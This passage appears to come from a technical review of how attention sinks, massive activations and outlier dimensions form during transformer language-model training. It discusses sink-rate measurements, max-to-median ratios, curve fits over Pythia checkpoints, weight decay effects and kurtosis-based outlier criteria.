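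Averaging α(1) over heads without applying a threshold removes the artificial jump. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models (2026)* reports this average for each layer, as does *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes (2026)* for its own models trained with Pythia-410M's architecture. The average doesn't show how α(1) varies across heads, since a value of 0.3 can come from ten heads at 0.3 or from three at 0.9 and seven near 0.04. Reporting both statistics takes almost no extra work because they come from the same attention weights. If the average starts to rise well before the rate does, the earlier date is the better estimate of when the change began.

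### Random and repeated tokens

An attention sink should not depend on the content of the text, and Gu and colleagues tested this on fully trained models. The sink rate hardly varied across the 17 types of text in the Pile, which range from legal opinions to computer code. They then tested the models on random tokens, and on a single random token repeated for the whole sequence.

| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One repeated token |
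|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

Most sinks still appear when the input is random tokens, so they don't depend on meaningful text. But the sink rate in Mistral-7B drops by 22 points on random tokens, so a study should use the same kind of input throughout.

The paper proves why repeated tokens produce these zeros. LLaMA and Mistral use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys according to position without changing the token vectors, so attention scores depend on the distance between tokens. If every token is the same, all the vectors entering the first layer are identical, and so are their value vectors. Any weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector, so every position receives the same attention output. The MLP then treats every position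 alike, so the vectors entering the second layer are also identical, and the same argument applies to every later layer.

When the input is one token repeated, nothing sets the first token apart. According to Gu and colleagues, all the repeated tokens get massive activations, which spreads the attention out. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models (2025)* likewise reports that rotary embeddings make it hard for a model to distinguish the first token from its repeats.

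The proof is weaker for the attention weights. With no position information, each of t repeated tokens receives exactly 1/t of the attention. With rotary embeddings, the rotation makes some distances score higher than others, and the paper can only give an upper bound that shrinks as the sequence grows. If scores can range between −2 and 2, the bound at 64 tokens is 0.46, which would still allow a sink, so the measured zeros are stronger evidence than the proof.

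GPT-2 behaves differently because it adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding, so identical tokens at different positions start with different representations. In GPT2-XL, the sink evidently follows the first position vector. When Gu and colleagues swapped that vector with the fifth and again gave the model repeated tokens, the sink rate at the first token fell from 62.3% to 1.4%, and 57.6% of heads had a sink at the fifth token instead.

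In checkpoint studies, it helps to check how the test sequences begin. A document that opens with a run of blank lines or padding is a mild version of the repeated-token test, and could lower the measured sink rate even in a model whose sinks are fully formed.

### Sinks at other positions

A rate computed only for the first token misses sinks at other positions, which vary by model. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads (2024)* found two sink tokens in both Llama 2 7B and OLMo: the start token and the first delimiter, such as a full stop. In Llama 3.1 8B, it found only the start token. *House of Cards (2024)* found two sinks in Mistral-7B, one in Phi-3-mini, and none in the first eight layers of Gemma-2. *Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks (2024)* also reports sinks at colons and line breaks.

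The sink rate can miss a head that splits its attention between two sinks. If a head gives 0.25 of its attention to the first token and 0.25 to the first full stop, half of its attention goes to sinks, but neither passes the 0.3 threshold. This could matter especially for the OLMo series, where a head that moves attention from one sink to the other might drop out of the count.

A 64-token sample is also too short to include some sinks. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks (2025)* examined long reasoning texts and found sinks in DeepSeek-14B at tokens 1,120 and 2,768, among others. These tokens look ordinary up to layer 22 and become sinks after that.

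*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun et al.) uses a broader count, in which a head has a sink if any position in the first half of the sequence scores above the threshold. The restriction to the first half helps because few tokens can attend to late positions. In a head where each token attends only to itself, the last token scores 1, the one before it 0.5 and the one before that 0.33. Without the restriction, all three would count as sinks, though no token receives attention from any other.

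### Gu and colleagues' controlled runs

The measurements above come mostly from finished models. To see what affects the formation of sinks, Gu and colleagues trained their own small models, none of them Pythia or OLMo checkpoints, and changed one thing at a time. They also measured the Pythia family, but only after training had finished, and found sinks even in the 14-million-parameter model.

The default model follows the LLaMA design, with 10 layers of 8 heads and about 60 million parameters, excluding embeddings. It trains on a sample of 5 billion tokens from the Pile for 20,000 steps, with a million tokens in each batch, which amounts to about four passes over the data. The learning rate peaks at 0.0004 after a warmup of only 100 steps. All sink rates come from sequences of 64 tokens with no special start token.

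Under this setup, the sink appears between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and keeps strengthening. The final rate is 18.2%, equivalent to about 15 of the 80 heads. The 7-billion-parameter models have rates above 90%, so these experiments concern the early and partial formation of sinks.

It is unclear whether to convert the date to Pythia by tokens or by steps. The window of 1 to 2 billion tokens corresponds to roughly steps 480 to 950 in Pythia, mostly between the checkpoints at 512 and 1,000. Matching by steps instead puts it between the checkpoints at 1,000 and 2,000. The paper's batch-size runs give some reason to prefer steps. The final sink rate was between 16.2% and 18.2% for batches of 0.25 to 2 million tokens, with no trend, even though the largest batch meant training on eight times as much text as the smallest. But these are final rates, and the onset might still have shifted with batch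 size. Pythia also warms up its learning rate over 1,430 steps, which could delay its sinks because the learning rate strongly affects them.

### Learning rate and weight decay

With smaller learning rates, sinks emerged later and in fewer heads. Slower learning could explain this, so Gu and colleagues also trained the runs with smaller learning rates for more steps. In the four runs below, the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps is the same.

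| Peak learning rate | Steps | Final sink rate | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0008 | 10,000 | 23.4% | 3.79 |
| 0.0004 | 20,000 | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| 0.0002 | 40,000 | 16.8% | 3.68 |
| 0.0001 | 80,000 | 6.3% | 3.67 |

The extra steps did not close the gap. The last model has the lowest loss, meaning it predicts held-out text best, and it has by far the fewest sinks. The paper concludes that sinks emerge after "effective optimization", but in these four runs the sink rate doesn't simply follow the loss. Two checkpoints with equal loss can have quite different sink rates if their runs used different learning rates.

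Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, had an even larger effect.

| Weight decay | Final sink rate | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.2% | 3.72 |
| 0.001 | 15.4% | 3.72 |
| 0.01 | 15.2% | 3.72 |
| 0.1 (default) | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| 0.5 | 41.1% | 3.80 |
| 1.0 | 37.7% | 3.90 |
| 2.0 | 6.1% | 4.23 |
| 5.0 | 0.01% | 5.24 |

Sinks form without any weight decay, so weight decay is not their cause. The jump in the sink rate to 41.1% at a weight decay of 0.5 is much too large to be noise. The rate collapses at 5.0 because the model has barely learned to predict text (its loss is 5.24).

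Smaller differences are less reliable. The difference between 15.2% and 18.2% is hardly bigger than the spread among the batch-size runs, and a single run cannot establish a gap of three percentage points.

### The amount and layout of the training data

Gu and colleagues next kept the number of steps and the batch size fixed but trained on smaller and smaller samples of text, down to 50 million tokens, a sample repeated about 400 times over the run. With 50 or 100 million tokens, the sink rate stayed below 1% throughout training. Sinks therefore require varied data as well as many updates.

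The authors attribute this to the shortage of data rather than to overfitting, where a model memorises its training text. I would put less weight on that claim, because the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations well. The small-data models begin to overfit between steps 1,000 and 2,000, exactly when sinks appear in the default run. Neither problem should affect the early checkpoints of Pythia or OLMo, which were trained on text the model had seen only once.

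The layout of the training data determines where the sink forms. Replacing the first token of every training sequence with a random one kept the sink at the first token and raised its rate to 27.0%. Randomising the first two tokens moved the sink to the second token, where the rate was 14.1%, compared with 2.0% at the first.

Placing one fixed token at the same position in every sequence had the strongest effect. When that token came first, 74.1% of heads had a sink on it. When it came second or third, the sink moved with it, at rates of 69.0% and 69.6% respectively, and the first-token sink rate dropped to zero. Measuring only the first position would therefore miss the sinks in these last two models.

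These results suggest that one checkpoint series could show a sink rate several times higher than another solely because of how their training sequences start. Starting every sequence with the same special token gives the model a ready-made place for a sink, whereas cutting packed documents at arbitrary points does not.

### Removing the softmax constraint

The sink still formed under most other changes to the architecture. It formed with each of five kinds of position embedding, with no position embedding, with a single head per layer, and with normalisation applied after each block's output was added to the residual stream. That last arrangement gave a sink rate of 13.5%. It resembles OLMo-2's, but OLMo-2 normalises the block's output before adding it, so the result is only suggestive for OLMo-2.

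Two changes removed the sink from the first token. In one, Gu and colleagues gave each head an extra learnable key whose value vector was fixed at zero, so the head could place attention there without adding anything to its output. In the trained model, 73.3% of heads had a sink on the extra key and none had one on the first token, with no loss of accuracy. The first token seems to serve the same purpose in an ordinary model.

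The other change replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the other scores. A head can then give every token a weight near zero. To keep the measure the same, the team rescaled the weights to add up to one before calculating the sink rate, which fell to 0.4%. When they built the rescaling into the model, the rate was 30.2%. This comparison isolates the cause well, because both versions use the sigmoid and differ only in normalisation. At a billion parameters, the unnormalised sigmoid reduced the rate from 45.1% to 2.5%, while validation loss rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10.

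Theory and results from larger models support the same conclusion. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers (2026)* proves that softmax attention needs a sink to solve a task in which the model must respond only to a trigger, while ReLU attention, which can output exact zeros, does not. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models (2025)* keeps the softmax but multiplies the attention output by a learned gate that can shrink it toward zero. This eliminated sinks in models with 1 and 15 billion parameters, even after 3.5 trillion training tokens, so too little training does not explain their absence.

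Sigmoid attention may make training less stable. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* links its instability to large outputs at the start of training, which no normalisation limits. Gu and colleagues saw no instability in their billion-parameter model, but they checked during fine-tuning, long after the start of training.

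## Massive activations: the max-to-median ratio and its course over training

The size of massive activations in the residual stream is usually measured by the max-to-median ratio, which is the largest absolute activation at a layer divided by the median absolute activation. The sink rate doesn't measure this because it is computed from attention weights. The two main studies of how massive activations develop during training both use the max-to-median ratio, but they take the median over different sets of values.

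### Two versions of the ratio

Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, take the maximum and the median over every token and channel of a layer's hidden state. McClendon and colleagues use only the channels of the sink token:

all-token ratio = max |h(s, c)| / median |h(s, c)|, over all tokens s and channels c

sink-token ratio = max |h(s\*, c)| / median |h(s\*, c)|, over all channels c of the sink token s\*

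McClendon and colleagues identify s\* as the position with the largest activations, so the two numerators are usually equal. The denominators differ if the sink token's ordinary channels are larger or smaller than those of other tokens. In the invented five-token table used earlier to distinguish massive activations from outlier dimensions, the ratio is 12,000 over the whole table but 8,000 within the first token's row, where the median is 0.3 instead of 0.2.

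The all-token ratio doesn't show where the largest value is. The massive activation in that table is in channel 2, but if that channel were removed, the outlier dimension in channel 4 would still give a ratio of 44. A rising all-token ratio early in training could therefore come from either a massive activation or an outlier dimension.

### The ratio when there are no outliers

Even a layer without outliers has a ratio well above 1, because the largest of many random values is much larger than the median. Suppose the activations are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. The median magnitude is then 0.674 standard deviations. A typical maximum of N draws is the value z, in standard deviations, for which all N have an even chance of staying below it:

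P(|Z| < z)^N = 1/2

For the 1,024 channels of one token in Pythia-410M, z is 3.40 and the ratio is 3.40 / 0.674, or about 5.0. The same calculation for other sizes gives these null values:

| Model | Channels | One token | 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 128 | 4.1 | 7.0 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| Pythia-12B | 5,120 | 5.7 | 8.0 |

The null value depends only weakly on sample size. A full sequence in Pythia-12B has about 82,000 times as many values as one token in Pythia-14M, but its null ratio is less than twice as large. Real untrained networks may have somewhat higher ratios, since some tokens have longer vectors than others. A ratio of 30 would still be far above this range, but well below the 1,000 in Sun, Chen and colleagues' definition.

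### How the ratio develops in Pythia

Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues measured the all-token ratio after each of the 188 layers in nine Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. At each checkpoint they averaged over 10 sequences from RedPajama, an open collection of training text.

None of the models had massive activations at step 0. By the end of training, the largest ratio was 83 in the 14M model, 2,350 in the 1.4B model and 3,200 in the 12B model. The final ratio rises steeply with size up to 1 billion parameters, levels off, and rises again above 6 billion.

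A ratio of 83 is too low to meet the usual definition of a massive activation, and the activations themselves are also well below 100. They still dominate their layer, and 83 is about twelve times the null value. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues dealt with this in the first version of their paper by counting any top activation above 50 times the median as a candidate. In the current version, they just track the largest activation. A threshold of 50 would be more useful than one of 1,000 for dating an onset, because it is well above the null value and even the smallest model reaches it.

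The ratio varies little from one text to another. The standard error of the 10-sequence average was between 1.3% and 2.2%, depending on the model. The study has one training run per size, so this error doesn't include variation between training runs.

Over training, the ratio followed one of two patterns, depending on the layer's depth. In shallow and deep layers, it rose quickly, peaked within about the first 60,000 steps (126 billion tokens) and then declined. In middle layers, it rose roughly logarithmically until the end of training. In Pythia-1B, the ratio peaked early in layers 1, 2, 3 and 16 and rose logarithmically in layers 4 to 15. The difference between the two patterns was clearest in models with at least 410 million parameters.

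This division resembles the depth pattern in finished models, where massive activations appear in the early layers and shrink in the last few. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that each of the three largest activations stays at the same token and channel through most of the middle layers. If Pythia behaves the same way, the twelve similar curves in Pythia-1B are mostly repeated measurements of one value as it passes through the residual stream, so they provide much less evidence than twelve independent measurements would.

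The cause of the early peaks is unknown. In the last layers, the blocks that cancel massive activations may get better at it as training continues, which would lower the ratio there and leave the middle layers unchanged. The shallow layers lie below the block that writes the massive activation, so their peak may involve a different value.

### The five-parameter curve

Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues fitted one formula to all 188 curves:

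r(t) = A · e^(−κx) · ln(x) + K, where x = τt + t₀

Here t is the training step. The symbols κ and τ follow McClendon and colleagues, who changed them from λ and γ so that λ could stand for weight decay. The five parameters have these roles:

- A sets the height of the rise.
- κ is the decay rate. If it were zero, the curve would be a pure logarithm and would never turn down.
- τ converts training steps into the curve's own units of time. At τ = 0.0001, x increases by 1 every 10,000 steps.
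- t₀ is the value of x at step 0, so it sets how far along the curve training begins.
- K is the level that the curve eventually approaches. It is also the curve's value at x = 1, where the logarithm is zero, so a curve with t₀ = 1 begins and ends at the same ratio.

The peak comes where the slope is zero. Differentiating the formula gives

dr/dt = A · τ · e^(−κx) · [1/x − κ ln(x)]

The bracket is zero when x ln(x) = 1/κ. Writing u for ln(x) turns this into u · e^u = 1/κ. The function that solves this equation for u is known as the Lambert W function, so x = e^W(1/κ) at the peak, and

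t_peak = (e^W(1/κ) − t₀) / τ

Suppose κ = 0.124 and t₀ = 1. Then x ln(x) must equal about 8.05, so x is about 5. The peak comes at step 40,000 if τ = 0.0001 and at step 200,000 if τ = 0.00002. Pythia's training stops at step 143,000, so the second curve would rise throughout training.

In the first version of the paper, Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues concluded that a peak exists only if κ is at most 1/e, about 0.368. This condition came from a sign error in the derivative, which the current version corrects. The curve has exactly one turning point for any positive κ, although that point comes before step 0 if t₀ is large enough.

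The fitting procedure kept κ positive, so every layer with a rising curve has a predicted peak, even if its data show no sign of one. This makes the paper's account of the middle layers hard to interpret. According to a figure caption, they would rise monotonically if training continued, but the discussion refers to layers that need more than 143,000 steps to reach their predicted peaks. These two cases can't be told apart from the data, because a curve with a very late peak looks almost the same up to step 143,000 as a curve with no peak.

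### A close fit without an onset

The five-parameter formula fits the curves very closely, with an average R² (the share of a curve's variation that a formula accounts for) of 0.984 over the 188 layers. A step-response curve, which engineers use to describe how a system settles after a sudden change, fits less well. Its R² averaged 0.976 in Pythia-1B, compared with 0.992 for the five-parameter formula, and 0.803 in Pythia-12B, compared with 0.966.

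The paper also claims that the pattern becomes more regular as models get larger, but its results leave this in doubt. One table gives an average R² of 0.931 for the 14M model and 0.983 for the 160M model, while another gives 0.996 and 0.931. Nearly the same set of values appears in both tables but for different model sizes, so at least one table is probably mislabelled.

A high R² is also weak evidence about when the ratio began to rise. On the rising part of the curve, both e^(−κx) and the bracket in the derivative shrink as x grows, so the slope is greatest at step 0 and falls steadily until the peak. The steepest-rise definition would therefore place the onset at step 0 for every rising curve this formula produces. The formula cannot represent a ratio that stays near its untrained value for several hundred steps before rising, but such a delay would barely affect R², because several hundred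 steps are a tiny part of 143,000.

The measurements could be more informative than the fitted curves, depending on which checkpoints they cover. The paper describes at least 37 "regularly spaced" steps per model. If 37 checkpoints were spread evenly over the whole run, they would be about 4,000 steps, or 8.3 billion tokens, apart. If massive activations form at about the same time as the sink in Gu and colleagues' small model, which by token count is roughly steps 480 to 950 in Pythia, an evenly spaced series would have no checkpoint between the untrained network and one well after the change.

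The dataset card for *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* lists a different schedule. It includes step 0, the powers of two up to 512, then steps 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000. Over the rest of training, the gaps widen from 2,000 steps to 10,000. The card gives a total of 39, but the list has 37 entries, as in the paper. "Regularly spaced" is therefore probably a loose description, and the study seems to have used the early checkpoints.

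It is less clear whether every fit used them. The paper also mentions a minimum of 27 data points for each layer, ten fewer than 37. Ten checkpoints run from step 1 to step 512, so some fits may have left those out, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

If the card is accurate, the released data can locate an onset near step 1,000 to within 488 or 1,000 steps. The files contain the three largest activations and the median for each sequence, layer and checkpoint, so a researcher can apply any threshold without running a model. They omit token positions and channel numbers, so they can't show whether the largest value is at the first token or whether it moved between channels.

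A newer series of checkpoints allows the onset to be dated more precisely. Dahiya (2026), in *pythia 160m seed42 dense*, released a re-run of the first 10,000 steps of Pythia-160M, with a checkpoint every 50 steps (105 million tokens) between steps 100 and 3,000. The re-run's loss stays within 0.056 of the deduplicated Pythia-160M's from step 2,000 onwards, but at step 1,000 the two differ by 0.287. The runs therefore differ most around the time when the onset seems likely, so a date from the re-run may not hold for the original.

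### Predicting the curve from the architecture

Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues argue that a model's design determines how its massive activations develop, so engineers could predict them before training. To test this, they trained several standard prediction methods to estimate each curve's five parameters from features such as layer position, width and number of attention heads. The table gives the best R² any method achieved on the 20% of layers held out for testing.

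| Parameter | Best R² on test layers |
|---|---|
| K, the eventual level | 0.847 |
| κ, the decay rate | 0.664 |
| A, the height | 0.476 |
| t₀, the offset | 0.447 |
| τ, the time scaling | 0.056 |

Always guessing the average would score about zero, so the architecture barely predicts τ. One method scored −1.571, far worse than guessing the average. These poor predictions undermine the claim about timing, because the peak formula divides by τ. If the estimate of τ is half its true value, the predicted peak comes twice as late. The paper acknowledges that τ and t₀ are harder to predict and suggests that timing may depend partly on optimisation or the order of the data.

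Even the score for K is probably too high. The data was split by layer, so the test layers came from the same nine models as the training layers, and neighbouring middle layers have very similar curves. A prediction method could therefore do well by identifying which model a layer came from. Holding back all the layers of one model size would be a fairer test of whether the method works on a new design.

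The study also recommends changing the architecture to control massive activations, for example by using more, smaller attention heads to lower K. This advice rests on correlations among nine models whose width, depth and head count mostly increase together. The study did not include training a model with a different number of heads to see whether K changed. The paper's first version included similar advice on shifting the peak through τ, which has since been removed.

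### When the ratio rises and the activation falls

In the 2026 follow-up, McClendon and colleagues trained a 51-million-parameter model for 40,000 steps and recorded its activations every 50 steps. At the sink token, they tracked the magnitude of each channel, the sink-token ratio, and the root-mean-square over all channels.

At layer 5, the ratio rose throughout training to about 400. The massive activation peaked near step 20,000 and then shrank for half the run, but the ratio kept rising because the median fell faster. The five-parameter formula fitted the ratio with an R² of 0.999.

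The invented example below has a sink token with 100 channels. One is dominant, nine are fairly large and 90 are small, so the median is the value of a small channel.

| Checkpoint | Dominant channel | Nine large channels | 90 small channels | Ratio | Root-mean-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 each | 0.5 each | 80 | 9.9 |
| B | 60 | 20 each | 0.4 each | 150 | 8.5 |
| C | 50 | 10 each | 0.2 each | 250 | 5.8 |

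From A to B, the dominant channel grows but the root-mean-square falls, because the nine large channels shrink by more than the dominant one grows. From B to C, the dominant channel shrinks too, but the ratio rises by two thirds. A plot of the ratio alone would show steady growth, even though the token's overall scale fell by about 40%.

Raw magnitudes fell in almost every large channel of the real model, including those with no massive activation. All 98 large channels at layer 2 rose and then fell, as did 382 of 398 at layer 5. Larger channels tended to peak later. McClendon and colleagues treat this only as a tendency because the comparison excludes any channel that would have peaked after step 40,000.

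The root-mean-square is worth recording because training seems to respond to it more than to any single channel. When the team doubled the weights that write the massive activation and continued training, 73% of the excess was gone after 300 steps. When they instead scaled the 16 largest channels together to raise the root-mean-square by the same amount, 71% was gone after 300 steps. The test covers only the 51M model, at a stage when other channels were still similar in size to the massive activation.

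### Which channels become massive

McClendon and colleagues found that the three channels that were largest at the end of Pythia-410M's training had held the top three ranks since about step 4,000, or 8.4 billion tokens. The lower ranks were less stable. Ranks at step 8,000 correlated only about 0.5 to 0.7 with final ranks, and one channel ranked fourth for a time but later collapsed.

In the 51M model, the largest value took more steps to settle in one channel. It moved from channel 221 to 308 and then to 207, where it stayed from about step 5,000. The max-to-median ratio would not show these moves because it uses whichever channel is largest at the time, so a smooth early curve can combine the growth of two or three channels.

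The two settling times are close in steps but far apart in tokens. With the 51M model's small batches, 5,000 steps covered only 0.25 billion tokens, about one thirty-fourth of what Pythia-410M had been trained on by step 4,000. This weakly suggests that channel identity depends more on the number of updates than on the amount of text, as Gu and colleagues' batch-size runs suggested for sinks, but the models also differ in size, data and learning rate.

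The winning channels differ between runs of the same architecture:

| Model | Seed | Three largest channels at the sink token |
|---|---|---|
| 51M model | 1337 | 207, 399, 308 |
| 51M model | 2024 | 263, 114, 399 |
| Pythia-410M | Default | 357, 130, 966 |
| Pythia-410M | 1 | 110, 345, 27 |
| Pythia-410M | 2 | 424, 584, 216 |

No two of the three Pythia runs share any of their top three channels. This is consistent with chance, since three channels drawn at random from the 1,024 in each run would overlap only about 3% of the time. The number of massive channels, the onset layer and the position of the sink token also varied across seeds. Within a run, however, the top three channels were the same for ten unrelated texts.

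Once the largest channels are established, the gap between them and the other channels keeps growing. McClendon and colleagues measure it with a statistic they call isolation, which is the largest ratio between consecutive values when the sink token's 15 largest magnitudes are sorted. For example, a token whose list begins 40, 34, 29, 25, 21 and continues at a similar pace has an isolation of about 1.2. A list that begins 40, 38, 35, 2, 1.9 has an isolation of 17.5, because three channels are far above the rest. If the median is 0.1 for both tokens, they have the same max-to-median ratio of 400.

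In Pythia-410M, isolation was near 1 early in training and reached about 17 by step 143,000. The sink-token ratio largely settled by around step 10,000. The measurements cover only eight checkpoints, including steps 8,000 and 16,000, so the ratio could have levelled off anywhere between those two steps.

This early levelling is hard to reconcile with the 2025 study's finding that the ratio in middle layers rose logarithmically until the end of training. The different medians could explain the discrepancy. If ordinary tokens' activations shrank relative to the sink token's, the all-token ratio would keep rising after the sink-token ratio had settled. McClendon and colleagues also selected the layer with the highest ratio separately at each checkpoint, whereas each 2025 curve follows one layer. Calculating both ratios on the same Pythia checkpoints would resolve the discrepancy.

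The top three channels became more isolated because other channels shrank. From step 16,000 to 143,000, the top three grew and then declined slightly, while the channels just below them shrank at different times. The top three's share of the sink token's squared length rose from 55% to 99%. McClendon and colleagues describe step 16,000 as near the onset of emergence, but this fits only the start of the later separation, because by then the same three channels had long been the largest and the max-to-median ratio had largely settled.

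The three surviving channels can partly compensate for one another. At step 16,000, removing any one of them reduced the average attention to the sink by 0.004 to 0.015. Removing all three reduced it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects. Tracking only one channel could therefore miss a change in the group. The team could not determine why some large channels survive and others collapse.

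### Weight decay and the height of the peak

McClendon and colleagues traced the rise and peak of the massive activation to a balance between two forces on the weights that write it into the residual stream. If w is the vector of those weights, AdamW, the optimiser in their experiments, updates it by the rule

w_new = w − η(g + λw)

η is the learning rate, and λ is the weight-decay coefficient. g is the gradient after AdamW has divided each element by its recent typical size. Ignoring a very small term, the squared length of w changes at each step by

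2η(−⟨w, g⟩ − λ‖w‖²)

The first term is the gradient's push on w along w's direction, and the second is the pull of weight decay. The weights grow as long as the push is stronger.

The height of the peak depends on how the push changes as w gets longer. McClendon and colleagues assume that the activation is proportional to the length of w and that the gradient's component along w weakens in inverse proportion to the activation. The quantity −⟨w, g⟩ is then a constant C, and growth stops when

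‖w‖ = √(C/λ)

The peak height should therefore scale as λ^(−1/2), so halving the weight decay makes the peak about 41% higher.

The team tested weight-decay coefficients of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 in the 51M model. The peak height scaled as the coefficient raised to a power between −0.51 and −0.57, and stronger decay made the peak come earlier. With no weight decay, the activation did not peak during the observed period. The team used this sweep to choose how quickly the gradient's component weakens, so the match with −1/2 does not confirm the theoretical model. The growth before the peak is better support for it. At a constant learning rate, the same assumptions imply that the length of w grows with the square root of time, and the team measured growth of that form.

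The balance account seems useful for the height and rough timing of the peak, but it doesn't explain the decline that follows. At a weight decay of 0.1, the length of w increased from 10.8 to 11.5 while the activation fell by about 19%. The team did not establish why the same length of weights produced less activation. The weights also kept growing after the point where the two forces should have cancelled, which is hard to reconcile with the account.

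A more direct experiment tested whether weight decay causes activations to fall. Starting from a checkpoint near the peak, the team trained for another 8,000 steps with and without weight decay, using the same batches and a constant learning rate. The median activation fell by 11% over the period compared with decay on, but kept rising with it off. The massive activation levelled off at a constant learning rate instead of declining. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for weight decay's effect on the median than for its effect on the massive activation. If the median falls by 11% while the largest value holds steady, the max-to-median ratio rises by about 12%.

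*Which the Eye Fears* (2026) splits an AdamW update into its parts and estimates how each would change the massive channels at the next step. Weight decay would shrink them, especially in the final layer, but AdamW's accumulated state would outweigh this, so the full update would enlarge them at every layer. This supports the idea of opposing forces, although the estimates cover only the next update, not the whole course of training.

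*Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) reports a raw maximum that was still rising late in training. In Ling-mini, another open model family, the largest activation rose from 7,648 after 5 trillion training tokens to 9,024, 9,600 and finally 10,240 after 20 trillion. The total increase was a modest 34%, and the first rise was more than twice as large as either of the others. The change in the ratio is unknown because these are raw magnitudes without medians. Still, they make it unsafe to assume that every long training run has a peak like the one at step 20,000 in a small model.

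## Outlier dimensions: kurtosis, fixed channels and when they form

To identify outlier dimensions, researchers must choose how large a channel's values must be, at how many tokens and in which layers, and whether to examine activations or the weights that produce them. Published studies use different criteria, and the onset dates they report partly reflect those choices.

### Four criteria

Kovaleva and colleagues identified outlier channels using two weights in the LayerNorm at the end of each BERT layer, the scale that multiplies the channel and the bias added to it. If both are far from average, the channel's output is large for almost any input. Their usual cut-off was three standard deviations from the mean in at least half the layers, but they relaxed it to a third of the layers for BERT-large and to two standard deviations for RoBERTa.

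This criterion works poorly at the start of training. At step 0 every scale is 1 and every bias is 0, so there is no spread to compare with. Soon afterwards the spread is still tiny. If the scales vary by 0.001, a scale of 1.003 counts as unusual, although it has almost no effect on the activations. A study that dates outliers this way should also report the raw deviation.

He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, use activations. They take the root-mean-square of each channel over all tokens, s(j), and compute

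kurtosis = mean of s(j)⁴ / (mean of s(j)²)²

Both means run over the d channels. The result is 1 if all channels are equally large and approaches d if one channel dominates.

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, calculate kurtosis separately for each token. They subtract the token's mean over its channels, then divide the fourth moment of the result by the squared second moment. Normally distributed values score about 3. Other papers subtract 3 and report "excess kurtosis". *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* tracks this version during training. So a layer of independent normal activations with equal spread would score about 1, 3 or 0, depending on the paper.

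The top-1% criterion of Macocco and colleagues counts outlier channels without measuring how large their values are, and the count has an upper limit. Pythia-12B has 5,120 channels, so over 50,000 text fragments the top 1% contains 2.56 million values. A channel needs at least 25,000 of these values to qualify as an outlier dimension, so at most 102 channels can qualify. If each qualifying channel were in the top 1% for every fragment, the limit would be 51. The count could therefore fall because some channels had entered the top 1% for more fragments, leaving fewer of the 2.56 million values for other channels.

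| Criterion | Measured on | Value without outliers | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation weights | Scale and bias of each channel | No channels | – |
| Kurtosis of channel sizes | Each channel's root-mean-square over tokens | 1 | d |
| Kurtosis per token | The channels of one token | About 3 | About d |
| Top 1% of values | Each channel's median in the last layer | No channels | 2% of channels |

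### What kurtosis registers

Suppose a layer has 1,024 channels, all of size 1 except one of size 100. The mean square is (1,023 + 10,000) / 1,024, or 10.76. The mean fourth power is (1,023 + 100,000,000) / 1,024, or about 97,657. Dividing the second number by the square of the first gives a kurtosis of about 843. If a second channel also has size 100, the kurtosis drops to about 463, but the max-to-median ratio stays at 100.

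The table repeats the calculation for other sizes.

| Size of the large channels | Max-to-median ratio | Kurtosis with one | Kurtosis with two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.06 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.0 | 14.4 |
| 30 | 30 | 225 | 208 |
| 100 | 100 | 843 | 463 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,022 | 511 |

When k equally large channels dominate a layer of width d, the kurtosis is close to d/k. Kurtosis can therefore fall because the number of outlier dimensions is increasing.

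Kurtosis can also make a steady rise in one channel look like a sudden jump followed by a plateau. When a single channel grows from 3 to 30, the ratio rises tenfold and the kurtosis about 200-fold, but growth from 100 to 1,000 barely changes the kurtosis.

He, Noci and colleagues describe peak kurtosis in a model with 768 channels as more than four orders of magnitude above its value at initialisation, but the limits on kurtosis under their formula allow at most a 768-fold rise. They may have plotted the excess over 1, which can start close to zero and therefore grow by a much larger factor. If onset is defined as a multiple of the starting value, it would depend on which quantity is plotted.

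### How one sink token imitates an outlier dimension

A root-mean-square over tokens gives great weight to a few large values. Take a sequence of 1,024 tokens and a channel that is 3,200 at the first token and 1 at all the others. Its root-mean-square is

√[(3,200² + 1,023) / 1,024] ≈ 100

The layer's kurtosis is again about 843, the same as if the channel had been 100 at every token. A value of 3,200 is realistic because the largest activation in Pythia-12B is about 3,200 times the median at the end of training.

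Leaving out the sink token separates the two cases, because the kurtosis then falls to 1 if the channel was large only at that token and stays at 843 if it was large at every token. Leaving out only the first token isn't enough for models with another sink at a full stop or line break, because one remaining massive activation would restore the whole effect. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) removes all massive activations from the input before looking for outlier channels. Taking each channel's median over tokens should also work, because a few tokens cannot move it.

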